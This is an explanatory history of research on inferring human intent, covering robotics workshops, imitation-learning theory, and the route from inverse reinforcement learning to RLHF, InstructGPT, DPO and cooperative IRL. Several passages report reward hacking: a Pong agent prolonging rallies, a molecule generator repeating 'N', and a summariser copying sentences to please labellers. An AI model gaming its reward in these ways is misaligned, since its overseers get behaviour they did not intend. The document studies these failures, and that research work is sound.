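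The first of these would appeal to anyone who wants to collect fewer demonstrations. Filan's addresses a weakness of IRL that matters more for alignment, because a robot with a wrong model of how people plan will wrongly infer what they want.

Some alignment researchers also planned a workshop for roboticists in 2018, *Beyond Reward Engineering*. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, who had helped run Aligned Artificial Intelligence the previous December, proposed it with Abbeel and Marco Pavone. They cancelled it and gave no reason in their notice.

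In their surviving description of the problem, the organisers wrote that a good reward function has to prescribe the right action for a wide range of environments and users, and that a robot has to be able to plan with it. For a robot that helps people, they wrote, "the true reward function is to do whatever the user wants", so the robot has to infer it. They asked how to teach objectives efficiently, infer them from observation, and elicit them reliably from users. Learning people's preferences had been the first of the three challenges in the Aligned Artificial Intelligence call, but here the organisers mentioned neither alignment nor safety. Two of them had described much the same research to a different audience, so the absence of those words from a call is weak evidence that its organisers did not care about alignment.

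### Robots and everyday teachers

Two workshops at NeurIPS in Montreal in December 2018 studied human teaching in different ways. Mustafa Mukadam, Sanjiban Choudhury and Siddhartha Srinivasa ran Imitation Learning and its Challenges in Robotics on 7 December. They argued for imitation partly because a robot learning by trial and error in the real world can be hazardous. In NeurIPS's *Imitation Learning and its Challenges in Robotics*, they listed three problems: generalising from a few demonstrations, behaving safely around people, and using demonstrations from several sources, some of them poor.

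The second problem is the clearest discussion of safety in any of these calls. The organisers saw "safety overrides" as a burden on the user, and wanted robots that needed as few as possible without becoming too cautious. At the Barcelona safety workshop, Smitha Milli and her co-authors had asked whether a robot should always let people switch it off. They treated the power to intervene as a protection in case the robot had misunderstood the person. The two aims are compatible, but a robot that rarely needs to be stopped won't necessarily let people stop it.

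NeurIPS's *NIPS 2018 Workshop book* (2018) lists talks by Chernova, from the 2016 organising team; Peter Stone, one of TAMER's two authors; and Dragan. The organisers also wanted the meeting to establish common benchmarks, a practical aim the safety workshops had not emphasised.

The next day Shashank Srivastava, Igor Labutov, Bishan Yang, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell ran the NeurIPS workshop *Learning by Instruction*. They had noticed that more and more people were talking to devices such as Siri and Alexa, and proposed that ordinary users should be able to teach such machines the way people teach one another, by conversation, gesture and demonstration. They asked how people behave when they teach a machine, which algorithms could learn from them, and what a practical system would need, but did not mention safety.

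Dragan, an organiser of Aligned Artificial Intelligence, nevertheless co-wrote three of the workshop's 21 *Accepted Papers*. With Rohin Shah, Abbeel and two others, she wrote about what a robot can learn about people's preferences from its surroundings before it acts. With Matthew Rahtz, James Fang and Hadfield-Menell, she wrote about software to help people design agents, and with Siddharth Reddy and Sergey Levine, she wrote about using reinforcement learning for imitation. Percy Liang, who had helped organise the first Reliable Machine Learning workshops, gave an invited talk, *Natural Language Supervision* (Liang, 2018). The *Call for Papers* (2018) allowed work that was already published or under review elsewhere, so a paper's presence on the list is no evidence that the workshop helped to develop it.

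### Imitation, Intent, and Interaction

The Imitation, Intent, and Interaction (I3) workshop met at ICML in Long Beach on 15 June 2019. Its seven organisers were Nicholas Rhinehart, Sergey Levine, Chelsea Finn, He He, Ilya Kostrikov, Justin Fu and Siddharth Reddy. Four of them were at Berkeley, and Rhinehart had recently visited Levine's group there. Their biographies, listed by I3 under *Organizers*, describe work on robotics, computer vision and language. None mentions AI safety, though Fu was interested in "how we can easily specify objectives" for agents.

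In their call on the ICML site, the organisers claimed that machines must understand human intent before anyone can deploy interactive systems in the real world. They regarded imitation learning and IRL as practical ways to specify objectives that are hard to program. They wrote that most research had dealt with one agent learning from plentiful demonstrations or feedback, and named three frontiers beyond it: inferring intent from language and other kinds of data, coping with several agents at once, and learning from incomplete information, such as a video that does not record the demonstrator's actions. They hoped to attract people from several disciplines, including robotics, cognitive science and AI safety.

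The *Accepted Papers* list for Imitation, Intent, and Interaction (I3) has 17 titles, which indicate who responded. The table below groups the papers by the main subject of their titles. A paper whose title fits two groups goes in the one higher in the table.

| Subject | Papers | What the group includes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation from observation | 4 | Learning from a demonstration without a record of the actions |
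| Several agents | 4 | Team sports games, communication between agents, reasoning about other agents, coordination with people |
| IRL and its theory | 4 | IRL for text generation, for many tasks and for predicting people's intentions, and its relation to copying |
| Rewards without hand-engineering | 2 | Rewards from spoken-style commands, and from pictures of success |
| Other | 3 | Reusable plans, control from images, exploration |

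Eight of the 17 papers are about the second and third frontiers. The first frontier, inferring intent from language and other data, had fewer papers, although one describes turning a person's running commentary into rewards. Many of the papers came from a few groups. Faraz Torabi, Garrett Warnell and Stone wrote three of the four papers on imitation from observation, and Warnell also co-wrote the commentary paper.

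No paper title mentions safety, and neither do any of the twelve talks in the *Schedule* (2019) for Imitation, Intent, and Interaction (I3). But titles are a crude measure of interest in safety. The paper on coordination with people, which used a cooking game, had Shah and Dragan among its authors. Researchers who cared about alignment attended, but they presented work on the workshop's own subjects.

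One of the two reward papers shows how close those subjects could be to alignment. Avi Singh and colleagues, including Levine and Finn, wanted robots to learn from camera images. Robohub's *end to end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* explains that engineers often have to install special sensors to measure success on each new task, such as thermal cameras that track a liquid. To avoid the cost of sensors, Singh and colleagues gave the robot about 80 images of a completed task, and it occasionally requested more labels from a user. The robot therefore learned its reward from human judgements, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

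### Why copying actions often fails

The last paper on the I3 list compared the two oldest methods of learning from demonstrations, behavioural cloning and IRL. Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, just copies the expert's actions. Newer methods based on IRL did much better when demonstrations were scarce, but it was unclear why, since both would copy the expert perfectly if they reached their ideal solution. Kamyar Ghasemipour, Richard Zemel and Shixiang Gu presented an answer at the workshop in June. The results described here are from their November version, *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019).

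They rewrote the methods as ways of reducing a divergence, a number that measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

It is zero when P and Q are identical, and its value generally changes if P and Q swap places. Let E(s, a) be how often the expert is in state s and takes action a, and let L(s, a) be the same for the learner. The divergence between them splits into two parts:

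KL(E(s, a) ‖ L(s, a)) = KL(E(s) ‖ L(s)) + average of KL(E(a | s) ‖ L(a | s))

The first part compares the states that the learner and the expert visit. The second compares the actions they choose in a given state, averaged over the states the expert visits. Behavioural cloning reduces only the second part, so its objective doesn't penalise the learner for straying into states the expert didn't visit. A cloned tidying robot might make a small error, end up beside the sofa where nobody demonstrated anything, and make a larger error there. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), one of the successful newer methods, compares states and actions together.

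AIRL also reverses the order of the two distributions, which is another possible explanation for its success. In the order used for cloning, the learner is penalized heavily for omitting anything the expert does, while in AIRL's order it is penalized heavily for doing things the expert rarely does. If half the demonstrators walk round a table to the left and half to the right, a learner with a limited policy may spread its probability over both routes under cloning but settle on one under AIRL. With few demonstrations, settling on one might be the better strategy.

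To separate the two explanations, Ghasemipour and colleagues built a method called FAIRL, which matches states as AIRL does but keeps cloning's order. In both methods a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the expert. AIRL rewards the learner with

h = log D − log(1 − D)

and FAIRL replaces this reward with −h eʰ. If matching states is what matters, FAIRL should do about as well as AIRL. If the order is what matters, it should do about as badly as cloning.

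They tested the methods on four simulated walking or running bodies. The experts were programs that had already learned to move well, and each demonstration included only every twentieth time step. The table gives the average total reward after four demonstrations, with each policy taking its most likely action.

| Simulated body | Behavioural cloning | AIRL | FAIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
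| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |

FAIRL matched or beat AIRL on most of the bodies, and both scored far higher than cloning. Even with 32 demonstrations, cloning still scored only 872 on the half-cheetah and 147 on the ant. DAgger, an older method in which the expert also gives the right action for states the learner reaches by itself, scored about as well as AIRL and FAIRL. This fits the same explanation, because Stéphane Ross and colleagues had designed DAgger to deal with unfamiliar states.

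Ghasemipour and colleagues called the result conclusive. It is strong evidence for these four tasks, though they ran each method from only three random starting points. The experts were also more consistent than people are. AIRL and FAIRL learn through practice in the simulator, whereas cloning learns only from recordings. A robot using AIRL or FAIRL in a real living room would have to practise there.

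The order of the distributions may still matter elsewhere, and Ghasemipour and colleagues left the question open. Ke, Choudhury, Srinivasa and colleagues (2019) developed a similar framework at about the same time in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*. Choudhury and Srinivasa also co-organised the 2018 imitation workshop. Ke and colleagues argued that AIRL's order is better when experts solve a task in several ways, because other methods may average different routes around a table and produce a path that runs into it.

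Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried matching states without demonstrations. They used a short program to specify the lines and points where a simulated robot arm should spend its time, then trained the arm to match them. The arm drew a wave on an imaginary cylinder, but the method did much worse at pushing an object than ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward function. The method gives people another way to tell a robot what to do, although they still have to describe the right states.

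The paper became a standard treatment of its subject. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, largely follows the paper's explanation of this family of methods. The only visible change to the paper between June and November was its title. The workshop may have improved the paper in that time, but the new title doesn't show what caused the change.

### Human in the Loop Learning

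Another ICML workshop, held the day before I3, used "human in the loop" in a much wider sense. According to ICML's *Human In the Loop Learning (HILL)* (2019), it combined the fourth Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning with a workshop on interactive data analysis systems. Researchers at the first wanted people to understand a model's predictions. ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* describes work on models that are simple enough to read and on ways to explain those that are not. Researchers at the second built tools that people use to prepare, label and explore data. Both workshops covered people working with learning systems, but neither was mainly about learning what those people want.

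The ten organisers included Shanghang Zhang, Fisher Yu, Been Kim, two people named Xin Wang, and Adrian Weller, who had also helped to run three of the safety workshops. The two halves stayed partly separate, with the data-analysis posters in the morning and the interpretability talks in the afternoon. Solon Barocas and Peter Eckersley then led a discussion of a California law on whether to release defendants before trial. Eckersley had presented a poster at the Aligned Artificial Intelligence workshop, but here he discussed decisions about people that courts were already making.

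Zhang, Wang and Yu organised the workshop again in 2020, with Jiajun Wu and Trevor Darrell. They moved the emphasis to systems that make decisions in the real world, such as self-driving cars and robots, and described learning as "a two-way dialog" between models and humans. The programme on the ICML site lists Dragan, Levine, Finn and Zemel, so the speakers now overlapped with those of the robot-learning workshops. Explanation remained a theme, but Kim, Weller and the other interpretability specialists no longer organised the workshop.

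The call for the HILL workshop in July 2021 widened the subject again by adding lifelong learning, in which a system keeps what it learned from earlier tasks and uses it in later ones. The workshop's special feature was human-inspired learning, and ICML listed the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik among the speakers. Two of the nine topics were about interpretability, compared with five of ten in 2019, and collecting and managing data was no longer a topic. Four of the previous year's speakers had become organisers, which may help to explain the wider range of topics.

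None of the three calls mentioned safety. The 2021 list of topics also omitted reward functions and preference comparisons, although researchers were already using both to train language models.

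## How did reward inference become a way to train language models?

Researchers at these workshops mostly used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and human feedback to teach robots and game-playing programs. By 2022 OpenAI was using closely related mathematics to train language models. Much of the connection comes from one rule, that a behaviour becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. Researchers applied it first to demonstrations, then to comparisons between video clips, and later to language models' answers.

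Two of the steps appeared at workshops in December 2016, one on adversarial training and the other on deep reinforcement learning. Neither workshop was about safety or human intent. The remaining steps came from main conference tracks or directly from laboratories.

### A probability for every demonstration

IRL needs a principle for choosing among the many reward functions that fit a demonstration, and Brian Ziebart and three colleagues proposed one in 2008, in the main track of AAAI, a large AI conference. Their method, maximum-entropy IRL, assumes that people usually do what earns them the most reward, that they sometimes do worse, and that large lapses are rarer than small ones. If τ is a trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, and R(τ) is its total reward, then

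P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Dividing by Z, the sum of exp(R(τ)) over every possible trajectory, makes the probabilities add up to 1. "Maximum entropy" means that the method picks the distribution that fits the demonstrations with the fewest additional assumptions.

Suppose the owner of the tidying robot has only two ways to cross her living room. Walking round the jigsaw has a reward of 2, and walking through it has a reward of 0. Z is then e² + e⁰, or 8.39. She walks round the jigsaw with probability 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88, and walks through it about one time in eight.

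The demonstrator therefore no longer has to be perfect. A reward of zero for everything also no longer fits every possible behaviour, because under it she would take the two routes equally often. If she keeps walking round the jigsaw, that is evidence against the zero reward. Adding 5 to both rewards still leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies Z and both of its terms by the same number. The robot can therefore learn how much better one route is than the other, but not how good either is.

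### The adversarial workshop paper

To fit the reward function, the robot looks for the rewards that make the demonstrations most probable. This requires Z, and so some knowledge of everything the person could have done but didn't. Ziebart and his colleagues calculated Z exactly, which is practical only in problems with few states. Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel handled larger problems with "guided cost learning", which they presented in the main track of ICML in 2016. They trained a policy to produce high-reward trajectories, then estimated Z from a sample of them, giving less weight to those the policy produced most often.

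Later that year, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that this procedure was equivalent to one that researchers in another field already used. They presented the paper at a workshop on adversarial training at NIPS in Barcelona. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces imitations, such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator estimates the probability D that an example is real. If real examples occur with probability p(τ) and the generator produces them with probability q(τ), the best possible discriminator gives

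D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ))

Finn and colleagues treated expert demonstrations as the real examples and a robot's policy as the generator. They then replaced p(τ) with the maximum-entropy formula:

D(τ) = [exp(R(τ)) / Z] / [exp(R(τ)) / Z + q(τ)]

The discriminator now contains a reward function, R, so it has to learn R and Z as it learns to tell the expert from the robot. Finn and colleagues proved that the discriminator's best value of Z is the estimate used in guided cost learning, and that with this value, training the discriminator changes the reward function exactly as maximum-entropy IRL would.

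The generator's side of the proof is short. Its loss is the average of log(1 − D) − log D, and with this discriminator the expression simplifies to

log q(τ) − R(τ) + log Z

The generator can't change Z, so it lowers its loss by raising the average of R(τ) − log q(τ). The first term is the reward, and the second, −log q(τ), is larger on average when the generator spreads its probability over many trajectories. Training therefore favours high reward without settling on a single way of getting it. AIRL, the imitation method from the previous section, gives its learner a reward h equal to this loss with the sign reversed. Justin Fu, who later helped organise the I3 workshop, and two colleagues developed AIRL from this form of discriminator.

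The equivalence holds only if the generator can calculate q(τ), the probability of its own output. Unlike many image generators, a language model can do this, by multiplying the probabilities of successive words. Finn and colleagues mentioned language as a possible application, but their paper contains derivations and no experiments. The researchers who first trained language models with rewards from people learned those rewards from comparisons instead.

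### From demonstrations to comparisons

A person may recognise a good backflip without being able to demonstrate one, particularly on a one-legged robot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind therefore asked people to compare short video clips. The paper appeared in the main track of NIPS in 2017.

They assumed that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

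P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that a reward model predicts for the two clips. This is the maximum-entropy rule with only two options, so Z is a sum of two terms instead of a sum over every possible trajectory. The probability depends only on R₁ − R₂. A difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula for paired comparisons in 1952, and chess ratings use the same idea. Christiano and colleagues added a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people make careless mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

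Training ran in a loop. The policy acted, and the program selected pairs of clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long. For each pair, a person said which clip was better, that they were equally good, or that she couldn't compare them. The reward model learned from her answers while the policy trained on the rewards the model predicted.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
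| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but failed to pass the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Half-cheetah running on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Stayed almost level for much of the time, but changes of scenery confused it |

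Christiano and colleagues gave the feedback themselves for the last three behaviours, which had no existing reward function to score them automatically. Contractors gave most of the feedback for the other tasks, usually taking three to five seconds per comparison. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback led to better play than the game's own score did, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. The evidence for human feedback is thinner than the table suggests, because the researchers ran each of the robotics and Atari tests with real people only once.

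The method failed when they collected all the comparisons at the beginning, because the reward model then captured only part of the task. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. This is reward hacking of a learned reward. The remedy was to keep asking people for comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they followed "the same basic approach" as Akrour and his co-authors, whose robots had learned from rankings years earlier. Their main contribution was to scale it up. Earlier experiments used small problems and hand-designed features, whereas the new reward models learned from dozens of joint movements or from the images on an Atari screen. Christiano's team estimated that training on an Atari game with about 5,000 comparisons cost $36 in human labour, at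 the US minimum wage, and $25 in computing.

The paper also cites work from one of the human-intent workshops. To choose which clips to show, the program looked for pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made the results worse. They thought it would be better to estimate how much the agent could learn from each answer, but left that to future work. For this idea they cited the poster on the cost of observing rewards that Krueger, Evans, Leike and Salvatier had presented at The Future of Interactive Machine Learning.

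### The reward-modelling agenda

Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind turned the approach into a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a laboratory paper. They proposed to divide alignment into two parts, in which a reward model would learn from the user's feedback what she wants, and an agent would learn how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. David Krueger, who had helped to organise the Aligned Artificial Intelligence workshop the previous December, was a co-author.

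The proposal depends on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. This is plausible for a backflip but less so for the design of a computer chip, which few users could assess. Leike and colleagues suggested training other agents to help with the judging, an approach they called recursive reward modelling. One helper could test the chip's speed in simulation, for example, and another could estimate how hot it would get. Each helper would learn from feedback on its own, easier task, and might have helpers too.

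Recursive reward modeling was an untested plan for the problem that *Concrete Problems* had called scalable oversight. If one helper made an error, the user could misjudge the chip, and the main reward model could then learn from her mistaken feedback. The agenda's simpler aim, training agents to do what their users intend, was applied to language models before the recursive method was.

### A penalty for changing too much

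Language models posed a difficulty that the simulated robots had not. A robot begins training with no useful behaviour to lose, but a language model has already learned grammar, facts and style from a huge amount of text. Training it only to earn reward can destroy much of that. KL control prevents this by charging the model for moving away from its starting point. If π₀ is the original model and π is the new one, the new model maximises

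average reward − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence described in the previous section, and β sets the penalty for each unit of change. Control theorists had studied this objective since at least 2007. Natasha Jaques applied it to music in 2016 as an intern with Magenta, a Google Brain project on machine-made art and music.

Jaques started with a network that had learned to predict the next note of a melody. It tended to wander and to play the same note over and over. *Tuning Recurrent Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, her November 2016 post for Magenta, describes a reward for following rules from a book on counterpoint, such as staying in key and returning after large leaps. The other part of the reward came from the probability that a frozen copy of the original network assigned to each note. Using the rules alone would have risked reward hacking, since a simple, dull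 tune could satisfy many of them.

The NIPS 2016 Deep Reinforcement Learning Workshop accepted a version of this work. *Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) presented it again at an ICLR workshop in Toulon the following April. The main-track version, *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017), appeared at ICML that summer and described three ways of training the network. All three methods reduced the share of notes in excessively repeated passages from 63.3 per cent to 0.03 per cent or less. Listeners preferred the new melodies in a test with 192 ratings. However, some results got worse. With one method, the share of notes outside the key rose from 0.1 to 28.7 per cent.

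The November post already contained the KL objective, the three training methods and the musical results. The ICML paper had two more authors, a fuller derivation and a second experiment, in which the network wrote chemical formulas for possible drugs. Training raised the share of valid molecules from 30.3 to 35.8 per cent. The network also learned to earn reward by writing "N" repeatedly, or a long string of carbon atoms, until the researchers added penalties for both. The penalty for diverging from the original model was evidently not enough to prevent reward hacking.

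Jaques and colleagues described maximum-entropy IRL as KL control with a flat prior. The generator in the GAN paper maximises R − log q, a sum of reward and variety that favours no trajectory in advance. KL control maximises R − β log(q / π₀), so it also favours trajectories to which the original model, π₀, gave a high probability. In Jaques's experiments π₀ was a model of melodies, and in later work it was a model of English text.

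### Language models at OpenAI

In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, combined the reward model with the KL penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They credited Jaques and her co-authors for the penalty and Christiano's 2017 paper for the way they questioned people.

They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. It wrote four continuations of a passage, and a person picked the best. The reward model learned to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the language model on

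r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where x is the passage, y is the continuation and r is the reward model's score. Averaged over the new model's continuations, the second term is the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for including it. It encouraged variety, kept the text coherent, and kept the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model had learned to judge.

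Training on 5,000 human choices was enough to change the style of a model's stories. People preferred the new model to the original on 88 per cent of passages when they wanted happy text and 86 per cent when they wanted vivid description. Summaries were harder. After 60,000 choices, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96 per cent of the posts, but slightly more often preferred a method that copied the first three sentences.

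Ziegler and colleagues had told the labellers to penalise mistakes but not copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and the researchers suspected that some labellers had been checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The model had therefore learned what the labellers rewarded rather than what the researchers wanted. Keeping it close to the original model did not solve this problem, because the labellers' judgements were at fault.

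Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from stories and summaries to almost anything a customer might ask. They called the result InstructGPT. OpenAI released the paper in March 2022, and it appeared in the main track of NeurIPS later that year. Training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
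2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a reward model learned from every pair in the ranking. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The model trained against the reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation model of step 1. This step used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

InstructGPT's first step is imitation learning and its second is preference comparison, two of the four ways of conveying a goal that researchers already had in 2016. It also simplified the reinforcement learning problem by limiting each episode to one prompt, one answer and one reward, whereas a robot chooses a long series of actions in a changing world.

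Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT invented facts 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The training also made the model worse at some standard language tests, but Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this loss by mixing in more of the original training on ordinary text.

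Ouyang and colleagues took their aim of following the user's intentions from the 2018 agenda, and Leike was one of the project's two leaders. The reward model learned something narrower than that aim. Its training judgements came from about 40 contractors, who had to guess what an unknown customer had meant and agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues therefore claimed to have aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mainly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and not with human values in general.

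### The best answer to the KL problem

Ziegler and colleagues had also written down, without a derivation, the exact policy that KL control is looking for. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, supplied a proof in the main track of NeurIPS. For a given prompt, the best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

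Each answer starts with its original probability, which the rule multiplies by exp(reward/β). Z is again the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes only a few lines. The objective is the average, over answers drawn from π, of

r(y) − β log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* gives r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z. After this substitution, π₀ disappears and the objective becomes

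β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z depends only on the original model and the rewards, so the only way to improve the new policy is to reduce the KL term. That term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the best policy.

To see what β does, suppose a model answers a question with a vague answer with probability 0.8 and a helpful one with probability 0.2. The reward is 0 for the vague answer and 1 for the helpful one.

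| | Vague answer (reward 0) | Helpful answer (reward 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| Best policy at β = 1 | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| Best policy at β = 0.5 | 0.351 | 0.649 |

At β = 1, the helpful answer's weight is 0.2 × e, or 0.544, and the vague answer's is still 0.8. Dividing each by their sum, 1.344, gives the second row. Lowering β to 0.5 reduces the penalty for change. The helpful answer's weight rises to 0.2 × e², or 1.478, which makes it the more likely answer.

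Always giving the helpful answer would earn more reward, but at β = 1 the penalty would be 1.609, for a total of −0.609. Leaving the model unchanged scores 0.2, and the best policy scores 0.295. Under this formula, if the original model gives an answer zero probability, no reward can make that answer appear.

### Training without a separate reward model

The best policy, π*, is hard to compute directly because Z is a sum over every possible answer, and a language model has far too many to add up. The same obstacle limited maximum-entropy IRL in 2008. OpenAI approximated π* with reinforcement learning, which meant running a reward model and repeatedly generating new answers during training.

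Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to remove Z. They worked at Stanford, apart from one co-author who was also at another institute, and published in the main track of NeurIPS. They began with the rearranged formula from the proof:

r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z

The preference model of 2017 depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β log Z is the same for both, and it cancels. If y₁ is the answer the person preferred and y₂ is the other one, the probability of her choice is

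σ( β log [π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)] − β log [π(y₂) / π₀(y₂)] )

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible under this formula. It needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers during training.

The example confirms the cancellation. At β = 1, log(0.405 / 0.2) is 0.705 and log(0.595 / 0.8) is −0.295. Each value is below the true reward by log Z, or 0.295, so the two still differ by exactly 1, as the true rewards do. As in IRL, adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. That ambiguity is now an advantage, because the method works without computing the constant.

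In each training step, DPO makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The change is larger when the model's implied rewards rank the two answers wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model could start producing nonsense.

Rafailov and colleagues tested models with up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's version to a human-written summary about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the usual reinforcement learning method at its best setting. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. When both models summarised news articles without further training, DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons with human-written summaries and the older method won 26 per cent. These results are good evidence that the simpler method could compete at that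 scale. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether it would do so on much larger models, or on prompts very unlike the training data.

The method spread quickly, and researchers began to adapt it. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) extends DPO to cases where people judge two answers equally good. Christiano and colleagues had allowed that judgment in 2017, but the basic form of DPO leaves it out. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats the original derivation and describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable than reinforcement learning.

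Chelsea Finn co-wrote both the DPO paper and the 2016 GAN paper, but the DPO paper cites neither the GAN paper nor Ziebart's. Rafailov and colleagues cited Korbak's paper and work on robot control for the formula for π*, and *Sequence Tutor* for the KL objective. The mathematics is closely related to maximum-entropy IRL, but the citations trace back mainly to work on reinforcement learning and KL control.

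### Imitation-learning theory returns

The strongest results often came from the two-stage method, even though its separate reward model and reinforcement learning should be unnecessary if DPO has the same best policy. Gokul Swamy, Sanjiban Choudhury and colleagues took up this puzzle in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, posted in March 2025. They had worked on imitation learning for robots. Choudhury had co-organised the 2018 workshop on imitation in robotics, and their co-author Andrew Bagnell had helped to invent maximum-entropy IRL.

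A reward model is trained only on people's comparisons, so it cannot contain more information about their preferences than the comparisons do. The answers that a language model generates during training add no such information, since no person has judged them. Swamy and colleagues showed that, under idealised conditions, the two-stage method and direct training should produce the same policy. They then examined several explanations for why the results differ in practice.

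The explanation they found best supported is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. A fairly simple reward model can then learn to judge well from a limited number of comparisons, and reinforcement learning only has to search the policies that are best for some simple reward model. DPO has to search all the policies the network can represent, which takes more data. If this is right, reinforcement learning's advantage over DPO should shrink on tasks where judging an answer is about as complex as writing one.

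Leike and colleagues had relied on a similar assumption in 2018, but they applied it mainly to the user who gives the feedback. Swamy and colleagues applied the idea to the network that learns from that feedback, which gave a reason to keep the reward model even though DPO does not mathematically require one.

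## What became of the work on machines that are unsure what people want?

A reward model gives each answer a single score, which reinforcement learning then treats as the goal. Other researchers designed machines that start out unsure what a person wants and treat her behaviour as evidence about it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, all at Berkeley, wrote most of the early papers. They proved under what conditions such a machine would accept correction, but only in very simple games. Developers of language models have so far made little direct use of the results.

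### A game in which only one player knows the goal

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a way of learning what people want. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee for itself. Giving the robot the goal of maximizing the person's reward solves this. The second fault is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person works as efficiently as she would alone, which rules out deliberate teaching.

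They therefore defined value alignment as a game between a human and a robot, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL):

1. Chance picks a starting state s and a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. Both players know the odds of each θ, but only the human sees which one came up.
2. At every step both players see the state and choose an action.
3. Both score R(s, aH, aR; θ), where aH is the human's action and aR is the robot's.

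Because the two players share a score, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, without anyone programming either behavior.

In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human very slightly prefers staples.

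| What she makes | Value of her items | What the robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Someone working alone would make two staples, and a robot using ordinary IRL would conclude that she much prefers staples. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 but gains over 4, provided the robot understands that she is teaching it.

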